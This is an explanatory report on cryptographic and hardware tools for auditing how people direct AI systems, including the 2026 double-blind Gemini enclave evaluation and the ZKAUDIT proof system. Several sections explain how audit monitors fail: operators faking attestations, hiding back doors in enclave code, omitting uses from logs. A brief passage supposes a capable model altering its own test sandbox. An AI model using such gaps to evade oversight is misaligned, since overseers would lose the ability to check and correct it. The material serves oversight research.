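# Structured transparency and privacy-preserving techniques for auditing AI use

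## What it means to check a claim about AI use without seeing the data

Structured transparency means arranging an information flow so that chosen parties learn agreed facts and nothing more. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets the public learn the count without learning how any person voted. Similarly, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns only whether a bag holds explosives. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) gives both examples and sets out a general theory of the subject. The name came from Eric Drexler, a researcher on emerging technologies.

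These techniques could be used to check claims about how people in charge of powerful AI systems use those systems. An AI system follows the instructions of a person or body, called its principal. An overseer, such as a regulator, a court or a company's board, may want to check a claim about those instructions, for example that a public chatbot had no orders to favour a candidate during an election, or that no executive used an unreleased model against a rival. The evidence often exists, at least for a while, because companies that run AI systems keep usage records, which show who instructed the system, what they told it to do and what it did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offered some customers no retention at all.

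Audited parties are reluctant to hand over such records because they contain trade secrets, other people's personal data and, inside a government, state secrets. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance and considers the law on it unsettled. The overseer therefore tends to get either all the records or only the audited party's word, and the audited party has both good and bad reasons to refuse full access.

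### Why handing over the records works badly

Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. The most basic is the copy problem: whoever receives a piece of information can then use it however they like, unless the law stops them. A regulator with a copy of a company's prompts could have it stolen by hackers, or reuse it in an unrelated case. Trask and colleagues do not expect technology ever to solve the copy problem fully.

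The bundling problem is that checking one fact often means revealing others. To prove your age at a bar, you show a card that also has your address on it. Cutting out the date of birth would not help, because no doorman would accept the scrap. A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation with a model, poses the same problem. A regulator may care about only one line, while the rest may describe unreleased products and the company's defences against abuse. But that line alone proves little, because the next line could cancel it.

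The usual solution to both problems is to appoint a third party who sees everything and keeps it confidential. But that third party then knows more than anyone else involved, so somebody has to watch them. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. It gets worse as the principal gets more important. For example, a foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to target an inspector who had read every prompt from a head of government.

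*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) applies the framework to AI and adds an edit problem, which is that whoever stores a record can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. This is arguably the worst of the problems for checks on powerful people, because the party under examination keeps the records. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) distinguishes auditability from verifiability. A system is auditable if someone can trace what it did, and verifiable if they can confirm that the trail is accurate and complete without blindly trusting whoever produced it. Most companies with decent logs have some auditability but very little verifiability.

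### Five properties and one system prompt

Trask and colleagues then list five properties that an information flow may need, and explain each using the example of a posted letter. To see how the properties differ in an AI case, suppose a company claims that its public chatbot ran with one particular system prompt throughout an election campaign, and that this prompt contains no instruction to favour a candidate. A regulator wants to check the claim, but the company will not show the prompt.

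Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. Here, the regulator has to test the prompt without any official reading it. The regulator may also have to hide the exact test from the company, which could otherwise word the prompt to evade it.

Output privacy limits what a recipient can deduce from an answer. A letter writer, for example, achieves it by leaving sensitive things out of the letter. A single "pass" or "fail" reveals very little about a prompt, but a regulator free to ask ten thousand yes-or-no questions could rebuild the text word by word, so the number of questions must be capped. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on the building blocks of such systems, lists this cap as a "query budget", alongside time windows and permissions that need several keys.

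Input verification addresses whether the data is authentic. The regulator must confirm that the text being tested is what the chatbot received during the period under review, and not a clean version written just before the audit.

Output verification provides assurance that the agreed test ran on that text and produced the reported result.

Flow governance, which the authors compare to a safe with a combination lock, determines who can change the arrangement, for example by adding a question, extending the check to another month, or switching it off. A company with sole control could end the check as soon as it produced an awkward answer, while a regulator with sole control could expand a narrow check into general surveillance.

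The five properties are in tension, especially privacy and verification, and Trask and colleagues do not always require all five. In their example of household energy data, they omit both input and output verification because nobody involved gains by falsifying the readings. In an audit of AI use, someone does have a reason to falsify the data. Without input verification, the audit could satisfy the other four properties and still give an answer about the wrong document.

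### The tools

A **commitment** is a short published code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It is usually built from a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code, such that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. The company takes its prompt m, picks a long random number r, and publishes c = Commit(m, r), which in the simplest version is the hash of the two joined together. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment* compares this to a message in a locked box, which the sender hands over now and opens later. The lecture notes *Commitments and the Random Oracle Model* give the two properties a commitment needs, which are hiding, meaning that c does not reveal m, and binding, meaning that the company cannot later produce a different prompt m′, with some other number r′, that yields the same c. Hiding requires the random number because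 without it, a rival could hash a million plausible prompts and look for a match. A commitment only guards against later edits, so a company can still commit to a prompt it never used.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a standard illustration, a person tries to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are not identical. The friend puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A person who can see the colours can answer correctly every time. If the balls were identical, the person would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

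Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof, and the game has all of them. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the checker. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement almost never does. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true. In the chatbot case, the statement might be "the prompt behind commitment c contains none of these phrases". But auditors use "completeness" to mean that the records under examination include all the use that took place. A proof can be complete in the cryptographic sense while covering only a tenth of the records. From here on, "completeness" has the auditors' meaning.

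A **secure enclave** is a hardware-protected part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the version in AMD's server processors. The chip encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's control software never holds, and it detects attempts to swap or replay that memory. It also hashes the software present at launch and signs a report of the result. A remote verifier can use this signed report, called an attestation, to check whether the enclave started with the expected software.

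The guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for it to hold. Here that means the chip, its firmware, AMD's handling of its keys, and the program inside the enclave. The verifier also needs to know the right hash in advance. If the software is open source and has a reproducible build, anyone can rebuild it from source into an identical file, so the verifier can compute the hash independently. With secret software, the verifier has to accept the hash the developer supplies and can confirm only that something with that hash is running. To address this, Imamura (2026) proposes in *Attestable Audit* that a publicly inspectable audit program examine the secret code inside an enclave, which then signs the verdict. Imamura's prototype ran a standard security scanner over Python code on Intel hardware.

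**Secure multi-party computation** lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three AI companies want to publish the total number of accounts they closed for election interference, but none will reveal its own figure. The first closed 12. It splits 12 into three random-looking pieces, 47, 81 and 84, using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, so their sum of 212 counts as 12. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, who do the same with their figures. Each company adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the sum. The announced sums, again wrapping at 100, add up to the true total (provided that it is below 100; real systems wrap at a much larger number), and no company has seen another's figure. The technique can also serve flow governance, because no computation happens unless the parties take part. Trask and colleagues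 note that it adds message traffic between the parties. More fundamentally, the basic method will not catch a company that enters 2 when the true figure is 12.

**Differential privacy** adds measured randomness to statistics so that no one person's data changes them noticeably. A company could publish how often people ask its model for legal advice, and a reader would learn almost nothing about whether a given person had asked. This protection has a strict mathematical bound, unlike the older practice of deleting names, which outsiders can sometimes reverse. The drawback for an overseer of powerful people is that it obscures each individual's contribution, which may be what the overseer is looking for.

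The oldest tool, which needs no mathematics, is a **trusted intermediary**, a person or body that sees the confidential material and reports only conclusions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a strict form, in which the verifier's representative studies the data in a controlled room while the audited party watches, and takes away only what they remember. An AI agent might one day do the job, with firmer guarantees that only the conclusion is released. Intermediaries bring back the recursive oversight problem, but they can also notice something odd that nobody thought to write a test for.

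### Four kinds of claim

What the tools can establish depends on what the overseer wants to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, splits verification into two tasks. The verifier first checks whether the uses a party declares happened as described and have the required properties, then checks that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. For claims about how people direct AI, a division into four works well, ordered from easiest to hardest.

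*Configuration* claims, such as "this model ran with these instructions", can be checked by comparing hashes, which enclaves do well. Ansari rates enclave attestation for AI models in use as "near-term", roughly two to three years from deployment, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari estimates that zero-knowledge proofs of the same claims need five to ten years of research, because generating a proof for a frontier model takes far too much computation.

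*Quantity* claims concern how much AI was used, for example that the ministry's account processed no more than a given number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) last month. All four providers in Ansari's survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, already count tokens per request, mainly for billing. Quantity claims are still harder to verify than configuration claims, which can concern a single run, because verifying an upper limit requires every request to have passed through an accurate meter.

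*Meaning* claims are about the content of requests, such as the claim that no request sought help in tracking down journalists' sources. Hashes cannot verify these claims because, as Asad and colleagues put it, a measurement is "identity, not behavior". Somebody or something has to read the requests and judge them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware "receipts" of which data a chip processed and how, but these still need interpreting. Either software on the device translates the receipts into the claim the verifier cares about, or a representative looks at the data. Cryptography can then show that an agreed classifier ran on the agreed records, but not that its judgments were right. For example, identically worded requests for a list of judges with their home addresses could come from a court's security office or from someone who wants to intimidate the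 court.

An *absence* claim is a claim that nothing else ran. Such claims are hard to check with the tools above, which all work on material that someone supplies. Imamura describes a smaller version of this problem, in which a developer runs many audits and presents only the favourable ones. A certificate shows that one audit gave one result, but not that no other audit failed. Imamura proposes that the overseer prescribe in advance which audits it requires. This prevents the developer from hiding unfavourable results from those audits, but it does not reveal an undisclosed second copy of the model.

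Baker and colleagues consider how to verify the absence of undeclared AI use at the scale of nations, with methods such as comparing a data centre's power draw with its declared workload. They focus on thousands of chips running for months, and they concede that smaller uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error. These methods could therefore miss a leader who gives a model a few hundred improper instructions, which would take very little computing.

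Other claims also depend on nothing being missing from the log. "No request sought X" covers all requests, including any that were never logged, and "no more than so many tokens" covers all tokens. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a party with something to hide will hide it there. By that reasoning, an overseer can be no more confident in most of these claims than in the completeness of the log, however good the cryptography is elsewhere.

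### When the audited party owns the machine

Most of these tools were designed to guard against a different adversary. Secure enclaves exist so that a business can rent a computer from a cloud company without letting that company read its data, and Baker and colleagues note that this is still the more common use. The positions reverse in an audit of AI use, where the party being audited often owns the computers, writes the software, keeps the records and employs everyone with a key to the server room.

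Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the AMD enclave design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to carry out invasive attacks on it. They add that the host typically also operates the control software, so the design trusts the same company in one role and distrusts it in the other. After researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed how to extract information by tapping the connection between processor and memory, Intel (2025) similarly repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. That position is reasonable when the host is a cloud company with a reputation to protect and little to gain from a tenant's data, but it is much weaker when the host is the suspect.

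*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a malicious operator can produce a valid attestation while secretly running the enclave on hardware under its own physical control, so the attestation will not reveal the problem. It proposes adding a signature from the cloud provider to show that the machine is in the provider's building and out of the operator's reach. This would help with an AI start-up that rents its servers, but it would do little where the audited company is itself the cloud provider or where a government can give the provider orders.

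Software raises the same issue, and exploiting it takes less effort. An owner who writes the program that runs inside the enclave can include a back door, and the attestation will still give the correct hash for that program. The defence is to publish the code and make the builds reproducible, but companies are reluctant to publish the code that runs their best models.

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use against different adversaries. Fifteen use technology already in commercial service. Against an operator with the resources of a state, Ansari rated seventeen inadequate and three partial, mostly because such an operator can run models on its own infrastructure, where the platform's meters and filters do not apply. These ratings are one researcher's judgements and not the results of attacks, but it is hard to fault the reasoning that a mechanism which depends on the operator's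 cooperation fails without it.

Cheating is still difficult and risky for an owner. Tapping a memory bus requires equipment and skilled staff who will keep quiet, and a published commitment makes it risky to alter the records later. Some principals will also want to be believed, and a proof that is hard to produce helps them because a dishonest rival would struggle to copy it. How well the tools work against an owner therefore depends on who else has access to the machine and how many accomplices the cheating would need.

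Trask and colleagues warn that even when every tool works, the tools are "morally agnostic" and enforce whatever information flow their designers choose. A company could train an algorithm on its users' online activity under perfect encryption, satisfy both input and output privacy, and use the results to manipulate those same users. Trask and colleagues write that any supposedly ideal arrangement should prompt the question "ideal for whom?" In AI oversight, the audited party will often help choose the agreed facts. For example, a government could prove that a ministry's public chatbot ran with approved instructions, under an arrangement that leaves out the model the minister's own staff use.

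## Testing Gemini in a secure enclave: the double-blind evaluations

In August 2026 Google announced that AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested one of its Gemini models inside a secure enclave. The testers did not see the model's weights, the closely guarded numbers that training produces, and Google did not see the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to keeping an exam paper away from the student until the exam. The participants believe this was the first double-blind evaluation of one organisation's proprietary model with another's closed test.

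The questions need protection because a model that has trained on a test will score too well on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the project, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. Leaks can happen without bad intent. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's online interface (its API) sends every question in readable form, and logs of those questions might end up in the next round of training data. Companies promise not to keep such logs, but the evaluator has to take their word for it. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no company that has handed over frontier weights so that an outsider could protect a benchmark.

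An API already hides the weights from the evaluator. The enclave also protects the questions from Google, so that is the guarantee to examine.

### How the hardware convinces an outsider

Before AVERI sends its questions to a rented machine that it cannot see, it first needs to know that the machine's processor is genuine. At the factory, the chip maker burns unique secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private key from them. The processor can sign messages with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot forge them. The chip maker publishes a certificate for each processor's public key, so AVERI can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip. The scheme fails if the secret numbers leak or if the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

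The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

The software then loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control to it. A back door in the operating system would therefore change the operating system's hash, and it could not hide the change, because the layer below computes the hash before the operating system starts to run.

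The chip signs the collected hashes to produce the attestation. AVERI sends a random number beforehand that the attestation must contain, so the operator cannot reuse an old attestation. The enclave also generates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the attestation. AVERI uses that key to set up its encrypted connection, so the connection can end only inside the enclave that produced the attestation. Otherwise, the operator could show AVERI a valid attestation from one enclave and send the questions to a different machine.

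AVERI still has to know what the hashes should be. If the builds are reproducible, it can compute them itself or ask someone it trusts to. One honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. AVERI releases its questions only if every hash matches.

This design has gaps even in theory. The lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor itself, are closed source, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues accept this because users already have to trust the chipmaker's signature. They add that this code is identical for every customer, which makes it a poor way to target one of them.

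A matching hash also identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the operating system allows remote login, an administrator can wait for the chip to sign the attestation, then log in and change the program. Enclaves therefore run cut-down operating systems that disable remote login, keyboard and screen. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could one day help test very capable models, because a model that altered its own sandbox would change the hash and the machine would halt. Their remote-login example suggests that this would not happen automatically, because the chip measures software as it loads and something else would have to keep checking afterwards.

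### Code that neither side wants to show

All this protects one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has two customers who also need protection from each other. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks the attestation, then sends in a balance. This achieves secure multi-party computation by using hardware instead of splitting the numbers into random pieces.

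It works because both millionaires can read the whole program, but Google would not let an outsider read all the code that runs Gemini, and evaluators may want to hide how they grade answers. OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, develops the open-source software PySyft to manage negotiations between such parties. Each side can first upload a mock version of its model or test, in the right format but with invented contents, so that the other side can write compatible code. Both then upload their real material and code. Each reviews the other's code, and PySyft runs nothing until both approve. The parties also choose who will receive the result. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off, but has no other extra power.

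For code that one side wants to hide, Trask, Messing and colleagues propose allow-listed redaction. They argue that any secret program consists of small operations that are not secret. Most of Gemini's design, for example, consists of steps such as adding grids of numbers, which public software libraries already contain. Google could black out the valuable lines, and a tool called syft-restrict would confirm that those lines call only operations on an agreed list. If nothing on the list can open a network connection or write to a place from which data leaves the enclave, the hidden lines cannot send the questions to Google.

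The method is harder to apply to the evaluator's code, because the evaluator receives the results. Hidden grading code could copy part of the model into the results file without using the network. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the list for evaluators must exclude operations that leak intellectual property, but they do not explain how to draw it up. Capping the size of the results might be a simpler defence, since a single percentage is too small to hold a model's weights.

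### The 2024 trial and the cost of agreement

OpenMined first tried the process in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this as a rehearsal that involved no secret material. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

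Each organisation ran a PySyft server on its own machines. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions, and both organisations inspected and signed the code. Their servers then sent the real files to the enclave, which returned the result to the researcher and shut down. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which would be a problem for a commercial model but not for GPT-2.

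The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes, approximately, writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

That ratio partly reflects the test's small size. With fifty thousand questions, the machine would have run for much longer, but the code review would have taken about the same time. On the other hand, the call was probably a small part of the human effort. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but they report no separate figure. In 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and they put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%.

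*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, reports a similar finding from interviews and workshops with AI companies, non-profits and researchers between 2021 and 2023. Collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked, because people found the low-level security guarantees hard to interpret and were unsure how the agreed policies would apply. People on the 2024 call asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it, but two years later such an indicator was still a long-term goal.

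This matters more for oversight than for benchmarking. A judge or board member is unlikely to compare hashes personally and will have to rely on an expert who can. That expert is a trusted intermediary, but sees far less than an inspector with the full records.

### The 2026 pilots

The 2026 pilots used real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model with closed weights. AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

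The test ran on one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, and AVERI sent its encrypted prompts. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second pilot, using its own unreleased prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask, Messing and colleagues give far less detail about this pilot than about AVERI's.

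Google risked little in these pilots. Epoch AI's *Google DeepMind* dates this version of the model to June 2025, fourteen months before the announcement. A successor was available for testing by March 2026, when Google published results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in its *Model Evaluation* (2026). The weights also never left Google's cloud, so the pilots did not test whether Google would trust an enclave on someone else's computers.

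Larger models would be harder to test in an enclave. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, the most powerful models have several terabytes of weights, and current enclaves are typically unsuitable for them. Two terabytes would fill at least 25 chips of the kind used in the pilots, before counting the memory needed to run the model. Connecting many chips also creates new ways for information to leak. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of the model.

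The accounts by Google, OpenMined and the joint technical team contain no scores. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but that report covers only the method and leaves out how many prompts AVERI used, how long the test took and how often Gemini gave a harmful answer. MLCommons, by contrast, normally publishes an overall safety grade and a grade for each hazard. The public therefore knows that a test took place but has learned nothing from it about the model's safety. The pilots were meant to try out the procedure, so the missing scores don't suggest that Gemini did badly. Running a test in an enclave does not oblige anyone to publish the result, so an overseer who wants it made public has to secure that agreement before the test begins.

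NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

### Google as model owner, cloud provider and verifier

Trask, Messing and colleagues claim that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave, and that a user who considers such collusion unlikely can be very confident in the result. The assumption that collusion is unlikely depends on the companies and their incentives, so it needs checking against the companies involved.

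In AVERI's test, Intel and NVIDIA made the chips and Google provided the cloud. Google also owned the model, so it was the party AVERI was hiding the questions from. In principle this is fine, because the enclave is designed to protect against a hostile cloud provider, and neither chip maker has an obvious reason to help Google read a safety test, even if Google is a large customer of both.

However, the pilots departed from the design in ways that would let Google bypass the enclave without help from Intel or NVIDIA. To their credit, Trask, Messing and colleagues admit all of these departures, even though half of the report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation.

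The pilots' most serious departure from the design was in the attestation. The design has each participant check the chip maker's signature and the hashes itself, so nobody has to trust a central service, but in the pilots Google's services signed and verified the attestation. If those services had wrongly reported a match, AVERI could have sent its questions to a machine that Google could read.

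The operating system had a related weakness, because AVERI could not independently confirm that it was built from the source code Google publishes. Google also publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can rebuild the exact file, because the build takes Google's private signing keys as an input. AVERI could therefore confirm only that the system matched the hash Google had published.

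Some of the code that runs Gemini also went uninspected. Allow-listed redaction requires a model to use operations from open-source libraries, and the team judged that removing Google's proprietary ones would take too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. The uninspected code ran in the enclave where the questions were readable. To leak them, it would have had to get past the surrounding software. The main barrier there was the operating system, which AVERI could not rebuild, so each gap makes the others more serious.

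Google also controls the building, which would let it attempt the kind of physical attack that Intel considers out of scope.

AVERI's protection against a deliberate attempt by Google, as a company, to read the questions depended largely on Google's own honesty. The outside review of the build process and the number of employees who would have had to keep quiet added some protection. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. The pilots protected much better against accidental leaks. The questions never passed through Google's ordinary API, so they could not end up in a training set by way of a routine log, and someone would have had to build a leak deliberately. Much contamination is probably accidental, so this is a real improvement over relying on a contract.

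The 2024 trial, which used public files, separated these roles better than the Gemini evaluations, which used secret ones. In 2024, Anthropic provided the model, Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation services, so Anthropic could not have faked a match without help from another company.

Some of these problems look fixable. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone can run an attestation service, as long as the users trust whoever runs it, so an evaluator could run its own. Google could also put the model in an enclave on a rival's cloud, if it trusts the technology enough to send its weights there. Publishing every operation Gemini uses would be harder, and Google has commercial reasons not to.

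### If the enclave held usage records

AVERI had no reason to falsify its own questions, and it did not have to prove that the set was complete because it was free to choose which questions to ask. An audit of how people use AI would lack both advantages.

Many of the same steps would work if a regulator wanted to know whether a company's executives had used an internal model to search a rival's private messages. The protected input would be six months of the company's usage records. The regulator would write a program using mock records, both sides would approve it, and the enclave would run it on the real records and release one number.

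The approval rule would need to change, however. In the pilots, either side could refuse to run a piece of code, and at worst a refusal meant a cancelled test. A company under investigation could refuse every awkward question, or switch off the enclave if the company was the one renting it. The regulator would need legal power to compel cooperation, or a list of questions that the company had accepted before anyone knew the answers.

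The regulator would also depend on a different part of the enclave's guarantee, the proof that the agreed program ran and produced the reported number. Hiding the records from the company's own cloud achieves little, because the company already has them. A company that supplied the cloud, the operating system and the verification service, as Google did, might be able to make up the number. A regulator investigating the company could not accept those gaps, though AVERI reasonably could for a set of test questions.

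Even with a perfect attestation, the regulator would learn only about the file the company supplied. The pilots had a mild form of this problem, because Google supplied the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe no check that these were the weights Google's customers use, so a more cautious version of the model could have gone through the same steps. Researchers at the AViD workshop gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. Such proof would let an evaluator compare the model it tested with the one in service.

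To show that usage records are authentic, the company would have to fix their contents at the time of use. For example, the software that serves the model could run in an enclave, sign each request and answer as it handles them, and publish a cryptographic commitment to the log every night. An auditor could also pick logged requests at random, run them through the model again and compare the answers. One group at the *AViD Workshop 2026* discussed how to log inputs and outputs securely and comprehensively for this purpose. Re-running requests takes careful engineering, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change a model's output.

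Neither signatures nor repeat runs would show that the log is complete. If an executive used a research copy of the model on an ordinary server, the signed log would omit that use and still pass every check. To establish completeness, the overseer would also need evidence about the copies of the model, such as where the company stores the weights and which machines can load them.

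## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models and their outputs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check a company's statement without trusting the company's hardware. The company can produce the proof on its own computers, unsupervised, and still have almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted, as long as the underlying cryptography holds. A secure enclave, by contrast, protects an outsider only if the machine's owner does not tamper with the hardware, which is a poor assumption when the owner is being audited. However, producing a zero-knowledge proof of a computation takes far more work than running the computation.

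### How one neuron becomes a proof

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with a few simple non-linear functions in between. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a single artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies two numbers describing the applicant, x₁ and x₂, by secret weights w₁ and w₂, adds a secret constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero (a function called ReLU). If w₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and b = 1, an applicant with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5 scores 12 − 10 + 1 = 3. The bank announces this score and wants to prove that it is correct without revealing the weights or the constant.

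The bank first publishes a commitment c to its three hidden numbers. It then writes the computation as constraints, which are conditions that all hold only if the computation was correct. If s is the sum before ReLU and y is the announced score, the constraints are:

- the hidden numbers are the ones behind c
- 4w₁ + 5w₂ + b = s
- y × (y − s) = 0
- y and y − s both lie between 0 and 15

The third constraint forces y to be either 0 or s, and the fourth makes it the larger of the two. Like the multi-party sums earlier, this arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, here 97 (real systems use a prime with dozens of digits). Negative numbers therefore become large ones. For example, −3 becomes 94. If the bank falsely announced a score of 0, the third constraint would still hold, but y − s would be 94, which is out of range. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica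 and colleagues, 2024) uses the same trick to find the larger of two numbers. For more complicated functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

To produce the proof, the bank encodes all the values, including the hidden ones, as polynomials and commits to them. If every constraint holds, a certain equation between the polynomials is true at every point. If one constraint fails, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With a 77-digit prime, there are so many possible points that checking a single random one will almost certainly detect the failure. The bank reveals only the values at that point, masked with extra randomness so that they reveal nothing about the hidden values. In practice, the bank gets the random point by hashing its commitments, and it cannot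 control the result, so the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check later.

The verifier checks this file against c, the inputs 4 and 5, and the score 3. The score gives the verifier one equation about the weights, and the proof reveals nothing more about them. Three applicants with positive scores would usually be enough to work out all three hidden numbers, with or without a proof, so there still needs to be a limit on how many queries an overseer can make.

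Rounding and the proof system's setup both matter to an auditor. Real networks use fractions, which the proof's arithmetic lacks, so the prover multiplies every number by a scale factor and rounds it. The proof then concerns a rounded copy of the model. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, put the resulting error at up to one part in a thousand and leave it to the audited company's own technical staff to check that it is below the regulator's threshold. Some popular proof systems also need a one-time setup involving a secret number, and anyone who learned that number could forge proofs. Many people contribute to the setup, and it is safe if at least one of them deletes their part. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point to an existing setup with more than 75 participants.

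### ZKAUDIT and its four audits

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZKAUDIT, which covers both how a company trained a model and what the model does.

The company first commits to every example in its training data and posts the commitments in sorted order. A public source of random numbers then fixes the order in which training uses the examples, so the company cannot pick an order that steers the result. For each training step, the company proves that it updated the weights correctly, and at the end it commits to the final weights. Outsiders now know that the hidden model came from the hidden data. Anyone can then propose an audit as a function F of the data and weights. The company runs F and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

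Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four audits:

- A censorship audit checked whether a film recommender ranked an item lower than a user would expect. It compared the item with a random sample of others. With 600 samples, which put the item's rank within 5 percentage points, the audit cost $0.42. With 14,979 samples, which narrowed this to 1 point, it cost $10.59.
- A copyright audit compared each of 1,020 training images of flowers with a rights holder's image, for $108, or about 10 cents an image.
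- A demographic audit, which computed summary statistics about the same training images, cost the same.
- A counterfactual audit asked how the film recommendations would have changed if the inputs had been different. This meant proving the training twice, and it cost $8,456.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the last figure with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. The comparison favors ZKAUDIT because the recommender covered only 3,706 films and 6,040 users. The image classifiers were also small. Proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds with the largest version at its highest precision, but checking the proof took only about 10 milliseconds.

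Of the four, the censorship audit comes closest to a check on powerful people. Suppose the owner of a social network told engineers to suppress an opponent's posts. The audit could detect this if the engineers changed the recommender's weights, but not if they added a separate filter that removed the posts after ranking.

ZKAUDIT also reveals the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), though not its weights. Companies may object to this, as Google's reluctance to remove proprietary operations from Gemini suggests. A company can also refuse an audit function that would reveal too much. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that outputs the training data, but a company could object similarly to many reasonable audit questions.

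### What proofs cost for language models

Proving the training of a large language model is still far from practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, and language models have billions of parameters and train for many thousands of steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats proofs of training as prototypes with a long-term goal. Most recent work instead proves inference, showing that a committed model produced a particular output.

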